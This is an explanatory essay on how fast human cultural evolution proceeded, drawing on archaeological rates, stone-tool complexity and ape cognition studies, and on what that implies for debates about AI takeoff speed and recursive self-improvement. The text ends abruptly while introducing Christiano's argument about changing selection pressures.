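# What the pace of human cultural evolution implies for how fast AI systems could self-improve

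## Cumulative culture, self-improving AI and the argument between them

Cumulative cultural evolution is the build-up of knowledge and technology over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone. Many anthropologists and biologists regard it as the main reason why humans, with much the same brain everywhere, can live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic. Writers on artificial intelligence use the same history to ask how fast AI systems would improve if they did the research that produces better AI systems. Some stress how abruptly, on the timescale of biological evolution, humans pulled away from other animals, and think AI could do the same. Others stress that it took a great many people many generations to assemble the knowledge behind human power, and doubt that a clever machine could skip that work.

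### What makes culture cumulative

The hunting bow of the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic shows how much knowledge can go into one object. Caribou hunters there have to shoot from a distance, so the bow must drive a heavy arrow fast. People elsewhere managed this with a long bow of yew or some other dense, elastic wood. The Inuit had driftwood, horn and antler, and a short bow made from these materials breaks if its maker simply thickens it for power. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the solution. Inuit bowyers made the bow thin from front to back, wide near the centre and tapering to the tips. They curved the unstrung bow backward so that it stored more energy once strung. Because wood, horn and antler withstand squeezing better than stretching, they lashed a woven web of sinew along the side that stretches. Other peoples glued their sinew on, but the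 Inuit probably had no glue that would hold in the cold and damp.

Boyd and colleagues think one able person could not work all of that out, and their best evidence is a community that lost the knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no bows, kayaks or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), although the streams were full of fish. The Polar Inuit remembered that such things existed but could not make them. Around 1862 Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit took them up immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. The quick adoption is evidence against the alternative explanation that the tools were no longer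 worth having. Still, this is one small community over forty years, so it is better evidence that such tools are very hard to reinvent than that nobody could ever reinvent them.

A technology like this comes from both individual and social learning. Individual learning, which the technical literature calls asocial learning, is learning by one's own trial and error. Social learning is learning from others, by watching, copying, reading or taking lessons. In 1846, ice trapped John Franklin's British expedition off King William Island. The expedition had a large library, a select crew and three years' food, but everyone on it died in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island in 1903 and 1904, had the Netsilik teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived with his crew. The comparison is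 imperfect because scurvy, and perhaps lead from tinned food, had weakened Franklin's men, but two years of individual learning did not give them the skills Amundsen learned from the Netsilik.

Neither kind of learning is enough alone. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the many definitions in use and drew out a common core of four conditions:

1. Someone changes a behaviour or an artefact, typically through individual learning.
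2. Others acquire the change through social learning.
3. The change improves performance.
4. The cycle repeats, so that later improvements come on top of earlier ones.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the result to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns one way and does not slip back.

Most animal traditions fail the fourth condition. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but the tradition doesn't develop further. Chimpanzees sometimes switch to a better foraging technique after watching others, but on a three-stage puzzle neither chimpanzees nor capuchin monkeys built on what they had learned to reach the later stages. Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there was no convincing case of cumulative culture in animals. Homing pigeons have since come close. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one bird learned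 a route home and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, through five "generations". The final routes were shorter than those of birds flying alone or in fixed pairs. This meets all four conditions, but a pigeon's route can improve only until it is efficient, whereas human technologies branch, combine and change their purpose. Shipbuilders, for instance, mounted rudders on the kind of iron hinge that smiths had made for cathedral doors.

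Genetic evolution also accumulates improvements, but its new variants are mutations, which arise regardless of whether they would be useful, and in animals they pass from parent to offspring. Within one lifetime, a person can deliberately look for an improvement and pass it to anyone willing to learn. An idea can spread even if the people who hold it have fewer children.

"Beyond what one person could invent alone" is the hardest part of the definition to test. Experimenters can show that solutions improve as they pass along a chain of people. But Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* that no laboratory experiment can settle the stronger claim about what an isolated person could achieve in a whole lifetime. Support for that claim has to come from historical cases such as the lost bows.

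### Machines that design better machines

Discussions of machines improving machines usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

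Getting from "could design a better machine" to "explosion" requires another assumption, because if each machine improves on the last by less than the one before, the series may flatten out. The philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis: increasing the designers' intelligence by some amount increases the intelligence of the systems they can design by the same amount. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the thesis and treats it as an open, quantitative question about how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He also distinguishes Good's idea from a general economic speedup. For example, the economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human minds, and found that it might double in size within months, with no mind in it smarter than a person.

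Recursive self-improvement is now the usual term for AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. In this sense, it comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers only a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has not reached that point. In one of the futures it describes, AI does most of the development work while people still choose research directions and judge the results. That would easily meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

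Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the "self" in the phrase is less clear than it sounds. Today's AI agents are many copies that share the same training, and any improvement loop also needs some signal to tell better from worse. The thing that improves would therefore be a system of models, tests, computers and, so far, people. Such a system is more like a population with a culture than Good's single machine was, which is partly why the human record seems relevant.

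### Fast, sudden and self-feeding

Arguments about an intelligence explosion often conflate three claims: that progress will be fast, that it will jump above its earlier trend, and that it will drive further progress. Any of these can be true without the others.

When people talk about AI takeoff, they usually mean its speed. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months or less, rather than many years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined fast takeoff more narrowly in his book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. All such definitions are hard to apply because it is hard to decide when a takeoff has begun and ended.

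In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that relies on economic statistics instead. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year doubling has to come first because any four years that contain a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, output takes more than 23 years to double. So in a slow takeoff the world first goes through several years of growth at roughly six times that pace, while in a fast one it goes almost directly from ordinary growth to doubling within a year. Even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history. The test measures output rather than AI ability, so ability could rise sharply while output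 hardly moved if companies and regulators were slow to allow AI systems into wide use.

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures its size by how many years ahead of that trend the new level arrived. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

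Progress can be fast without a discontinuity. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 show no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, though programs overtook every human player in that time. The land speed record, taken as a single series, shows none either, yet its rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. The size of a discontinuity can also depend heavily on the trend fitted to earlier data. AI Impacts puts the nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of its time in tonnage if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 years ahead if growth was already on a steepening curve. The 400-year figure would make the ship an example of a large jump without feedback, since building a large ship does not produce a better ship designer.

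Yudkowsky illustrates the causal claim that progress feeds on itself with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, though he warns that the comparison proves nothing about AI. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. The Chicago reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

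So the speed of a loop depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes, and we can't infer either from the fact that the loop exists. The world economy also reinvests its gains, and it grows by a few per cent a year. A loop can also slow down. If the return on work *w* is only its natural logarithm, an AI that invests 1,000 units gets back about 6.908, and if it reinvests that as well, the return rises to about 6.915 and then practically stops rising.

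### Two inferences from the human past

The first inference, from a sudden rise, owes most to Yudkowsky. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Humans came to far exceed other animals in power within a period that was short by the standard of biological evolution. (A factual claim about humans.)
2. The biological change that made this possible was small. (A factual claim about humans.)
3. Humans made their later gains, from farming to computers, without being able to enlarge, speed up or redesign their own brains. (A factual claim about humans.)
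4. In AI, too, a modest change in design or scale can produce a very large change in ability. (A claim that AI is relevantly similar.)
5. AI systems, unlike humans, can put their gains back into larger, faster and better-designed minds. (A claim that AI is relevantly different.)
6. Therefore AI may rise suddenly from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

As evidence that the change was small, Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He and Christiano have also disagreed about what the gap between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. The inference relies on a similarity and a difference, which support different conclusions. The similarity, if it holds, is that small changes have large effects, which is a reason to expect a discontinuity. The difference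 is reinvestment, which is a reason to expect feedback that might or might not produce a jump.

The second inference, from slow accumulation, runs:

1. Human power comes mainly from knowledge that has built up over generations, and much less from individual brainpower. (A factual claim about humans.)
2. That knowledge built up slowly by the standard of a human life, because many people had to make changes, try them out and copy the successes accurately. (A factual claim about humans.)
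3. The knowledge needed to improve AI builds up in the same way, through many trials whose results pass from one holder to the next. (A claim that AI is relevantly similar.)
4. AI systems could neither skip most of those trials by being clever nor get through them vastly faster than people do. (A claim that AI is relevantly similar.)
5. Therefore a clever AI would still need many years to get far beyond human ability.

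*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) defends a strong form of the first of these claims, that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations and not from innate brainpower. Part of the evidence is how often several people have invented the same thing independently, as with calculus and the telephone, which suggests to Henrich and Muthukrishna that the ingredients were already in circulation. Their thesis is about humans, and applying it to AI is a further step. Hanson took a similar position in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to arrive as the Industrial Revolution did, with various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries, each a starting point for the next.

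The factual claims in the two lists are compatible. A small biological change could have made human social learning just good enough for people to keep and build on earlier improvements. Culture would then have accumulated quickly compared with biological evolution, but slowly compared with a human lifetime. Someone who accepts this account can still draw either conclusion about AI, depending on whether AI systems have yet to undergo a similar small change and how long each round of trial, error and copying would take them.

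## How fast human culture changes

Both inferences depend on how fast human culture has changed, but few people have tried to estimate this. Their estimates range from culture and animals changing at almost the same rate to a difference of a factor of 100,000, mostly because they counted different things.

### Arrowheads and animal bodies

In 1949 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a unit for the speed of evolution, the darwin. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) in a million years. If a trait averages *x*₁ at one time and *x*₂ at a later time, and Δ*t* is the gap between them in millions of years, the rate in darwins is

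(ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Because the darwin uses logarithms, it measures proportional change. A tooth that grows from 10 to 11 millimetres changes at the same rate as a thigh bone that grows from 100 to 110 centimetres in the same time. Memorial University's *Quantification of evolutionary change* gives the example of skull capacity in the genus *Homo*, which rose from 850 to 1,330 cubic centimetres in a million years. The ratio is 1.565 and its natural logarithm is 0.45, so the rate was about 0.45 darwins.

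The same calculation works for artefacts. Suppose potters made pot walls 6 millimetres thick and their descendants a century later made them 7 millimetres thick. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.154, and a century is 0.0001 million years, so the rate is about 1,540 darwins. That is more than 3,000 times the rate for the skull.

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates like this from the archaeological literature with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. The archaeological rates cover things like the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pottery and window glass, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the length of Iroquois longhouses. The plain averages were 4,709 darwins for the technologies and 3,187 for the animals. These averages don't mean much, because a measured rate depends heavily on the time between the two measurements, and shorter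 intervals make change look faster.

The usual explanation for why measured rates of evolution are lower over longer intervals is that traits change direction. A beak gets longer and then shorter again, and the two changes cancel. Traits also have to stay within workable limits, so the total change can't keep growing with the time it is divided by. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, think the main cause is measurement error. A 1% error looks like evolution at 10,000 darwins over one year, but at only 10 darwins over a thousand years. To test the idea, they took several biological data sets and randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals, which destroys any real pattern. In the largest set, a curve fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, against 86.9% for a curve fitted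 to the real data.

Whatever the cause, a fair comparison has to use the same interval for both groups. For each group, Perreault fitted a line relating the rate to the interval and read the typical rate off it.

| Time between measurements | Technologies | Animal bodies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,000 darwins (1% change) | 76,000 darwins (1% change) | 1 |
| One year | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) | 1.5 |
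| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42%) | 61 darwins (6%) | 5.7 |

The percentages are easier to interpret than the darwins. A rate of 21,989 darwins means a change of about 2% in one year, and it can't be extrapolated to a million years. Over a period 1,000 times as long, technologies changed only about 16 times as much, and animals about four times as much.

Extending Perreault's line for animals suggests that they would take roughly five million years to change as much as technologies do in a thousand. This is only a rough estimate, because a small error in the line's slope could shift it several-fold. But it shows how a 5.7-fold difference in the amount of change can correspond to a difference of thousands of times in the time needed.

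O'Meara and Beaulieu distrust this way of plotting rates, even after corrections. Their criticism weakens the one-year comparison most, since slightly less precise measurement of artefacts could account for the gap between 1.5% and 2.2%. A 42% change is much harder to explain that way. There is also a bias in the other direction. When artefacts change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether people changed their habits or different people moved in. Perreault tried to use only cases where a population had stayed put, so he probably missed some of the fastest cultural changes.

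### Songs, novels and finches

In 2020 Lambert, Leroi and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result, that on the whole culture changed about as fast as animals did. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed 17,094 songs from the American charts (1960–2010), 2,210 car models (1950–2010), 2,203 novels (1840–1890) and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. For each group they tracked many traits over time, such as loud guitars in the songs, engine power in the cars and grief as a topic in the novels. They compared the rates of change with those of animals that biologists had watched evolving in the wild, including Darwin's finches on the Galápagos Islands and the scarlet tiger moth.

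Part of the explanation is that these animals evolve unusually fast. Biologists had picked them in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades, and the study treats them as close to the upper limit for animals. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault also objected that their generations last only about a year. He argued that to learn what culture did for humans, we should ask how fast an animal with a human generation time would evolve. Perreault's own study had made a similar check, setting a human generation at 20 years, and found that technologies changed more per generation than animals did over every interval.

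The evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi, who co-wrote the study, agrees that even the slowest of the cultural objects evolves faster than human biology, but he defends the comparison with short-lived animals. He argues that a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write, produce and release. The two researchers therefore disagree mainly about what counts as a generation in culture.

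The choice of traits matters at least as much. The data sets contained no computers or phones, and Leroi expects that computers would have shown very fast evolution. In the medical articles, many of the general topics of 50 years ago are still common, so a count of topics finds little change, although treatments have improved greatly. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) measured public attention instead, and found in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* that attention to cultural items had been rising and falling faster over several decades.

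A feature of a society can change slowly because it already works well. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* (Currie and Mace, 2014) used language family trees to estimate how often 28 features of society had changed among 112 Bantu-speaking societies in Africa and 100 Austronesian-speaking ones in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Roofing materials changed only about five times in the Bantu tree and twice in the Austronesian one, while household organisation changed about 39 and 49 times. Features that deal with the physical environment generally changed less than social ones. Currie and Mace argue that people can easily see when a roof or a crop is wrong for the place and soon drop it, whereas it is hard to say which inheritance rule is best. If that is right, how often a feature changes is a poor measure of how fast it improves.

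### Where the factor of 100,000 comes from

The AI researcher Quintin Pope reaches a far larger number in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (a "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in AI abilities). Pope counts steps of learning. An animal learns all its life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Humans pass on part of what they learn. The estimate then goes as follows:

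1. A generation lasts 20 years, which is about 631 million seconds.
2. A brain makes two updates a second, so one person's brain makes about 1.26 billion updates in a generation.
3. Only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture. That leaves the equivalent of about 126,000 updates.
4. Genetic evolution makes one update per generation, so culture moves about 100,000 times faster.

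Pope presents two updates a second as a conservative figure, and also assumes that one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives into the next generation. The result is proportional to that fraction. If one part in a million survived, culture would be about 1,300 times faster, and at one part in a billion it would hardly be faster at all. Nobody has measured the fraction, and it isn't obvious how anyone would, since most of what people learn (how to walk, where the neighbours live) is either the same for everyone or of no use to later generations.

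The fourth step also requires comparing the information gathered by a brain update with that gathered by an update through natural selection. Pope argues that the brain update probably gathers more. But selection can shift the frequencies of many genes across a whole population in a single generation, and counting that as one update is a choice. The result isn't a measurement in any case. Even if the inputs are far off, though, learning within a lifetime has vastly more steps than genetic evolution, so passing on even a tiny fraction of that learning can make an enormous difference. Pope uses this point to argue that AI has already had the equivalent gain.

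This explains why the figures are so far apart. Perreault and Lambert's team measured changes in traits such as size and style, while Pope counted opportunities to learn, and none of them measured what people were able to do. An arrowhead that is 42% longer is not 42% better, and it may be worse. A rate in darwins can't be calculated for something new, because the trait starts at zero, and zero has no logarithm. For example, it would not show the Polar Inuit getting their kayaks back after forty years without them, which changed how they fed themselves.

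### Three million years of stone tools

A technology's complexity is a somewhat better measure of capability than its size. Chipped stone tools are the only technology whose record covers nearly all of human evolution. The oldest known ones are about 3.3 million years old, and *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates statistically that deliberate flaking began about 3.9 million years ago.

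In *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, Paige and Perreault (2023) broke toolmaking down into 33 techniques, which they call procedural units, such as striking the stone with a hard hammer, rotating it between blows, heating it so it flakes better, and pressing flakes off instead of knocking them off. They then used published descriptions of tools from 100 archaeological sites to record which techniques the makers had used.

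*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) compares ancient stone tools with a baseline for how complex tools can get without cumulative culture. The baseline comes from tool use by chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which inexperienced people tried to make stone tools, and random flaking of stones. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmakers used one to six procedural units from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, which is within the baseline. From 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago, they used four to seven, at most slightly above it. After that, they used five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors probably relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

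So for well over two million years, the most complex known toolmaking gained about one step. People probably didn't keep losing the skill and starting again. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated African sites and found none long enough to suggest that toolmaking had died out. But an unbroken record doesn't prove that each generation learned the technique from the last. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that early toolmakers could probably have worked out these designs without copying the know-how. In that case, very little know-how may have been accumulating at all.

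The date of 600,000 years is less certain than the overall pattern. Paige (2022) had earlier analyzed almost 1,200 collections of tools in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, and concluded that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago, but was uncertain when the accumulation sped up. Most sites in the later work's sample date from the last few thousand years, and none are from South America, Asia or West Africa. Rare techniques tend to turn up only in large collections, so better-preserved recent sites could make the rise look steeper than it was.

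Greater complexity also doesn't always mean progress, since a simpler tool can do a job better. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that some of the studies people cite as evidence that complexity keeps growing show something else, such as a rising number of scientific contributions or new machines that descend from old ones.

### Bursts without a better brain

Archaeologists have often attributed sudden advances in the archaeological record to changes in the environment or the brain. One proposal is that a new cognitive ability caused a burst of new culture about 50,000 years ago. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, built a mathematical model to test whether culture could produce such bursts without either kind of change.

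In the model, each person has a small chance *p* of making a major invention, a "lucky leap", in each period of time. A population of *N* people therefore makes *Np* of them on average. A leap also makes a set of related tools worth inventing, and this causes small bursts. At the same time people forget tools. Each tool has a chance *q*/*N* of disappearing, which is lower in a larger population. With *n* major inventions in use, the population loses *nq*/*N* of them per period. Gains and losses balance when

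*n* = *N*²*p*/*q*

At that point the stock of inventions stops growing, apart from random ups and downs. It can stay there for a very long time.

A few inventions change the population, *N*, or how much people forget, *q*. A new way of getting food can support more people. In the simulations, such an invention multiplies the population by between 1.2 and 1.6. Because the level at which the number of inventions settles depends on *N*², it rises by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.6. Writing, or a reliable way of memorising stories, makes people forget less. If it halves *q*, the level doubles. After either kind of invention, the number of inventions climbs rapidly to its new level and then flattens out. Individual inventiveness, *p*, stays the same throughout.

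This shows only that culture could have produced the bursts. Kolodny and colleagues think that biology, environment and culture probably all contributed. With the same settings, their simulation sometimes produced long plateaus and sometimes fairly smooth growth, depending on when the game-changing inventions happened to occur. They also warn that a gradual process can look like a series of jumps if only scattered evidence of it survives.

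Still, the model weakens one step in the argument for a sudden rise in AI. If better food or memory aids can cause a burst, then a burst in the archaeological record is not by itself evidence that a small change in the brain had a huge effect. The model doesn't support expecting steady progress either, since a long quiet period in it is no evidence that the next period will be quiet.

### Which clock to use

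Whether all this was fast depends on the timescale. Nearly all of the growth in complexity happened in the last 600,000 years, less than a fifth of the stone-tool record, which is quick by the standard of evolution. But the increase from seven steps to 18 over that period averages one new step every 55,000 years, or more than 2,000 human generations. Perreault's line for technologies implies that the typical artefact changes in size by about 13% over a 70-year life, which an old person might have noticed.

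One problem with adjusting any of these rates for the speed of computers is the unit. Anything that doubles every year changes at about 693,000 darwins, which is faster than the highest of Perreault's 573 cultural rates, 614,969 darwins for the length of iron and steel arrowheads from Saskatchewan. The computing power used to train AI models could easily exceed that rate, but we could no more judge the models' abilities from this than we could judge hunting from the length of an arrowhead.

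The dispute over songs and moths is harder to settle for AI, because it is less clear what counts as a generation. A human generation is about 20 years, and a song generation may be one year. An AI generation might be one round of training and releasing a model, or it might be a single update during training, of which each round contains a great many. Pope's method of counting would give very different speeds for the two.

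Rates of human cultural change, whether measured in arrowheads or procedural units, combine delays with different causes, so they don't show what was holding people back. Some of the delay came from slow learning and forgetting, which faster machines with better memories might avoid. Some came from waiting for a harvest, for winter, or for a child to grow up. Anyone using these rates to forecast AI progress would have to separate the two kinds of delay.

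## The gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence about AI

The rate at which artefacts change does not show how much their makers' minds had to change. To judge that, writers on AI usually compare humans with chimpanzees. The two species last shared an ancestor about six million years ago. The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, and humans have vastly more power over the world. If a modest change in the brain produced that power, a modest change in the design of an AI system might similarly increase the system's power.

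### What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky gives a detailed version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He reasons that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so human evolution would probably have taken much less time if enlarging an ape's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human. He therefore thinks most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms, meaning how it processes information. Brain size matters mainly as an upper limit on how much more computing power the better algorithms needed. Running them did not take a hundred times as much brain, which is evidence against the view that each further step in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power.

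The brain's energy use, about 20% of the body's total, is also informative. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue a better use of energy, much as efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it. He concedes that this is hardly any evidence of how large the returns were. The growth also seems to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today.

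A rule from population genetics sets a rough floor under the returns. If a mutation raises its carriers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2*s*. In a population of *N*, the spread takes about

2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to more than 26,000 generations, or about half a million years. So if each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, the brain would almost have stopped evolving. Yudkowsky sees no sign of that in the fossils, where brain size plotted against time looks to him like a straight line or one that bends slightly upward. He adds that if returns had fallen off steeply, other species should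 nearly have caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none of them has left all the others far behind.

Having many more offspring doesn't require being much more intelligent, though. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if people preferred the cleverest available partner, a tiny gain in cleverness could have brought a large gain in offspring. Selection on the brain also probably grew stronger as human ancestors came to depend on it more, so a large gain in intelligence may have taken a great deal of selection. He concludes that the record leaves little room for steeply diminishing returns, which is a weaker claim than saying that a small change had an enormous effect.

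Yudkowsky made the stronger claim in a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that natural selection could add only a limited number of genes in the time available, yet humans became capable in many fields at once, and brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also design nuclear plants. He concluded that for some possible mind designs, a small change brings a large and very general gain. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment.

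*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. The essay also scales the timing of human evolution to the history of AI. The roughly seven million years it allows for the human lineage are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when complex animals became widespread. The same share of the time since AI's founding conference in the mid-1950s is about one year. The essay calls this conversion forced, and nothing about evolution implies that the two histories should keep the same proportions.

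### Children and apes on the same tests

The argument for a sudden rise is strongest if individual humans became much more intelligent. The cultural intelligence hypothesis suggests instead that humans first evolved special skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and understanding their intentions, and that children use these skills to learn other distinctively human ways of thinking from their culture. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

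Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. All the participants did the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, and included following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved the cups. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. Tomasello and Moll (2010) explain that if humans simply had more general brainpower, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on every kind of task.

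| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

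The averages fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis very well, but the individual tasks fit it less well. Chimpanzees were far better than the children at using the stick, while the children were better on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before touching anything, such as choosing the cup that rattled. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctively human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be an improvement in individual reasoning, which Yudkowsky's argument requires.

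Guessing also exaggerates the contrast. Lucky guesses were possible on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so an ape that understood nothing would score lower on the social tasks. Among tasks with two options, the children led by 26 points on reading intentions, a social task, and by 24 points on the rattling cup, a physical one. Much of the difference in the averages therefore comes from copying, where apes almost never succeeded and guessing was no help.

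It is also unclear how finely the tests measure intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 13 macaques and five baboons, whose brains are much smaller than apes' brains. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on most scales. Chimpanzees did better than the monkeys on causal tasks, mainly because no monkey used the stick. They also did better than the macaques on spatial tasks, but the macaques beat both ape species on the tasks about gaze and intentions. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

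These results may mean that social skills changed unusually fast in the human lineage after a long period of little change. Schmitt and colleagues consider this plausible, but warn that many of the tasks came from research on child development and may miss real differences between other species. If the tests can barely distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are only weak evidence that the two reason equally well about physical things.

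Age also affects the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were two and a half. Human adults would do much better than either group. Herrmann and colleagues attribute most of that later improvement to culture, but a child's brain also matures, and a study of toddlers can't separate the two effects. Still, the copying result is hard to dismiss. Even before school, humans are very good at the kind of learning that cumulative cultural evolution depends on, while apes in these tests were very poor at it.

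### Reasoning and culture arrived together

A historical argument also attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues that the great difference in power arose between early humans and people today, over thousands of years of cultural change, rather than between chimpanzees and early humans. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics if someone had taught them. The stone-tool record fits this account, since most of the growth in complexity came late.

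Yudkowsky replies that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra, "even in a million years". A species needs to be able to think of new things before sharing them does much good, and sharing in turn makes thinking more valuable. When two causes depend on each other, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them. Yudkowsky does accept that the more of the human advantage we attribute to writing or to large populations, the less we can attribute to better brains.

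Comparing living species doesn't solve the problem. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* points out that a trait can be unusual in modern humans without having caused their rise. Modern wolves and chihuahuas differ greatly in temperament, but nobody would attribute this to latent loyalty in the chihuahua's ancestors. Similarly, children's talent for copying may have developed because culture had already become important. Large brains may also have evolved partly because there was already a lot to learn.

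It matters for AI whether the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes more from better reasoning or from learning from others, because the two work at different speeds. Better reasoning could help as soon as someone built it into a system, whereas an ability to learn from others helps only once there is a lot worth learning. AI systems trained on human writing start with much of that knowledge, so neither explanation of human history applies to them directly.

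### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, offers another way to explain the gap. He accepts that humans pulled ahead abruptly but thinks this says little about AI, because natural selection was not aiming at the abilities in question. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines this case in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. It goes like this:

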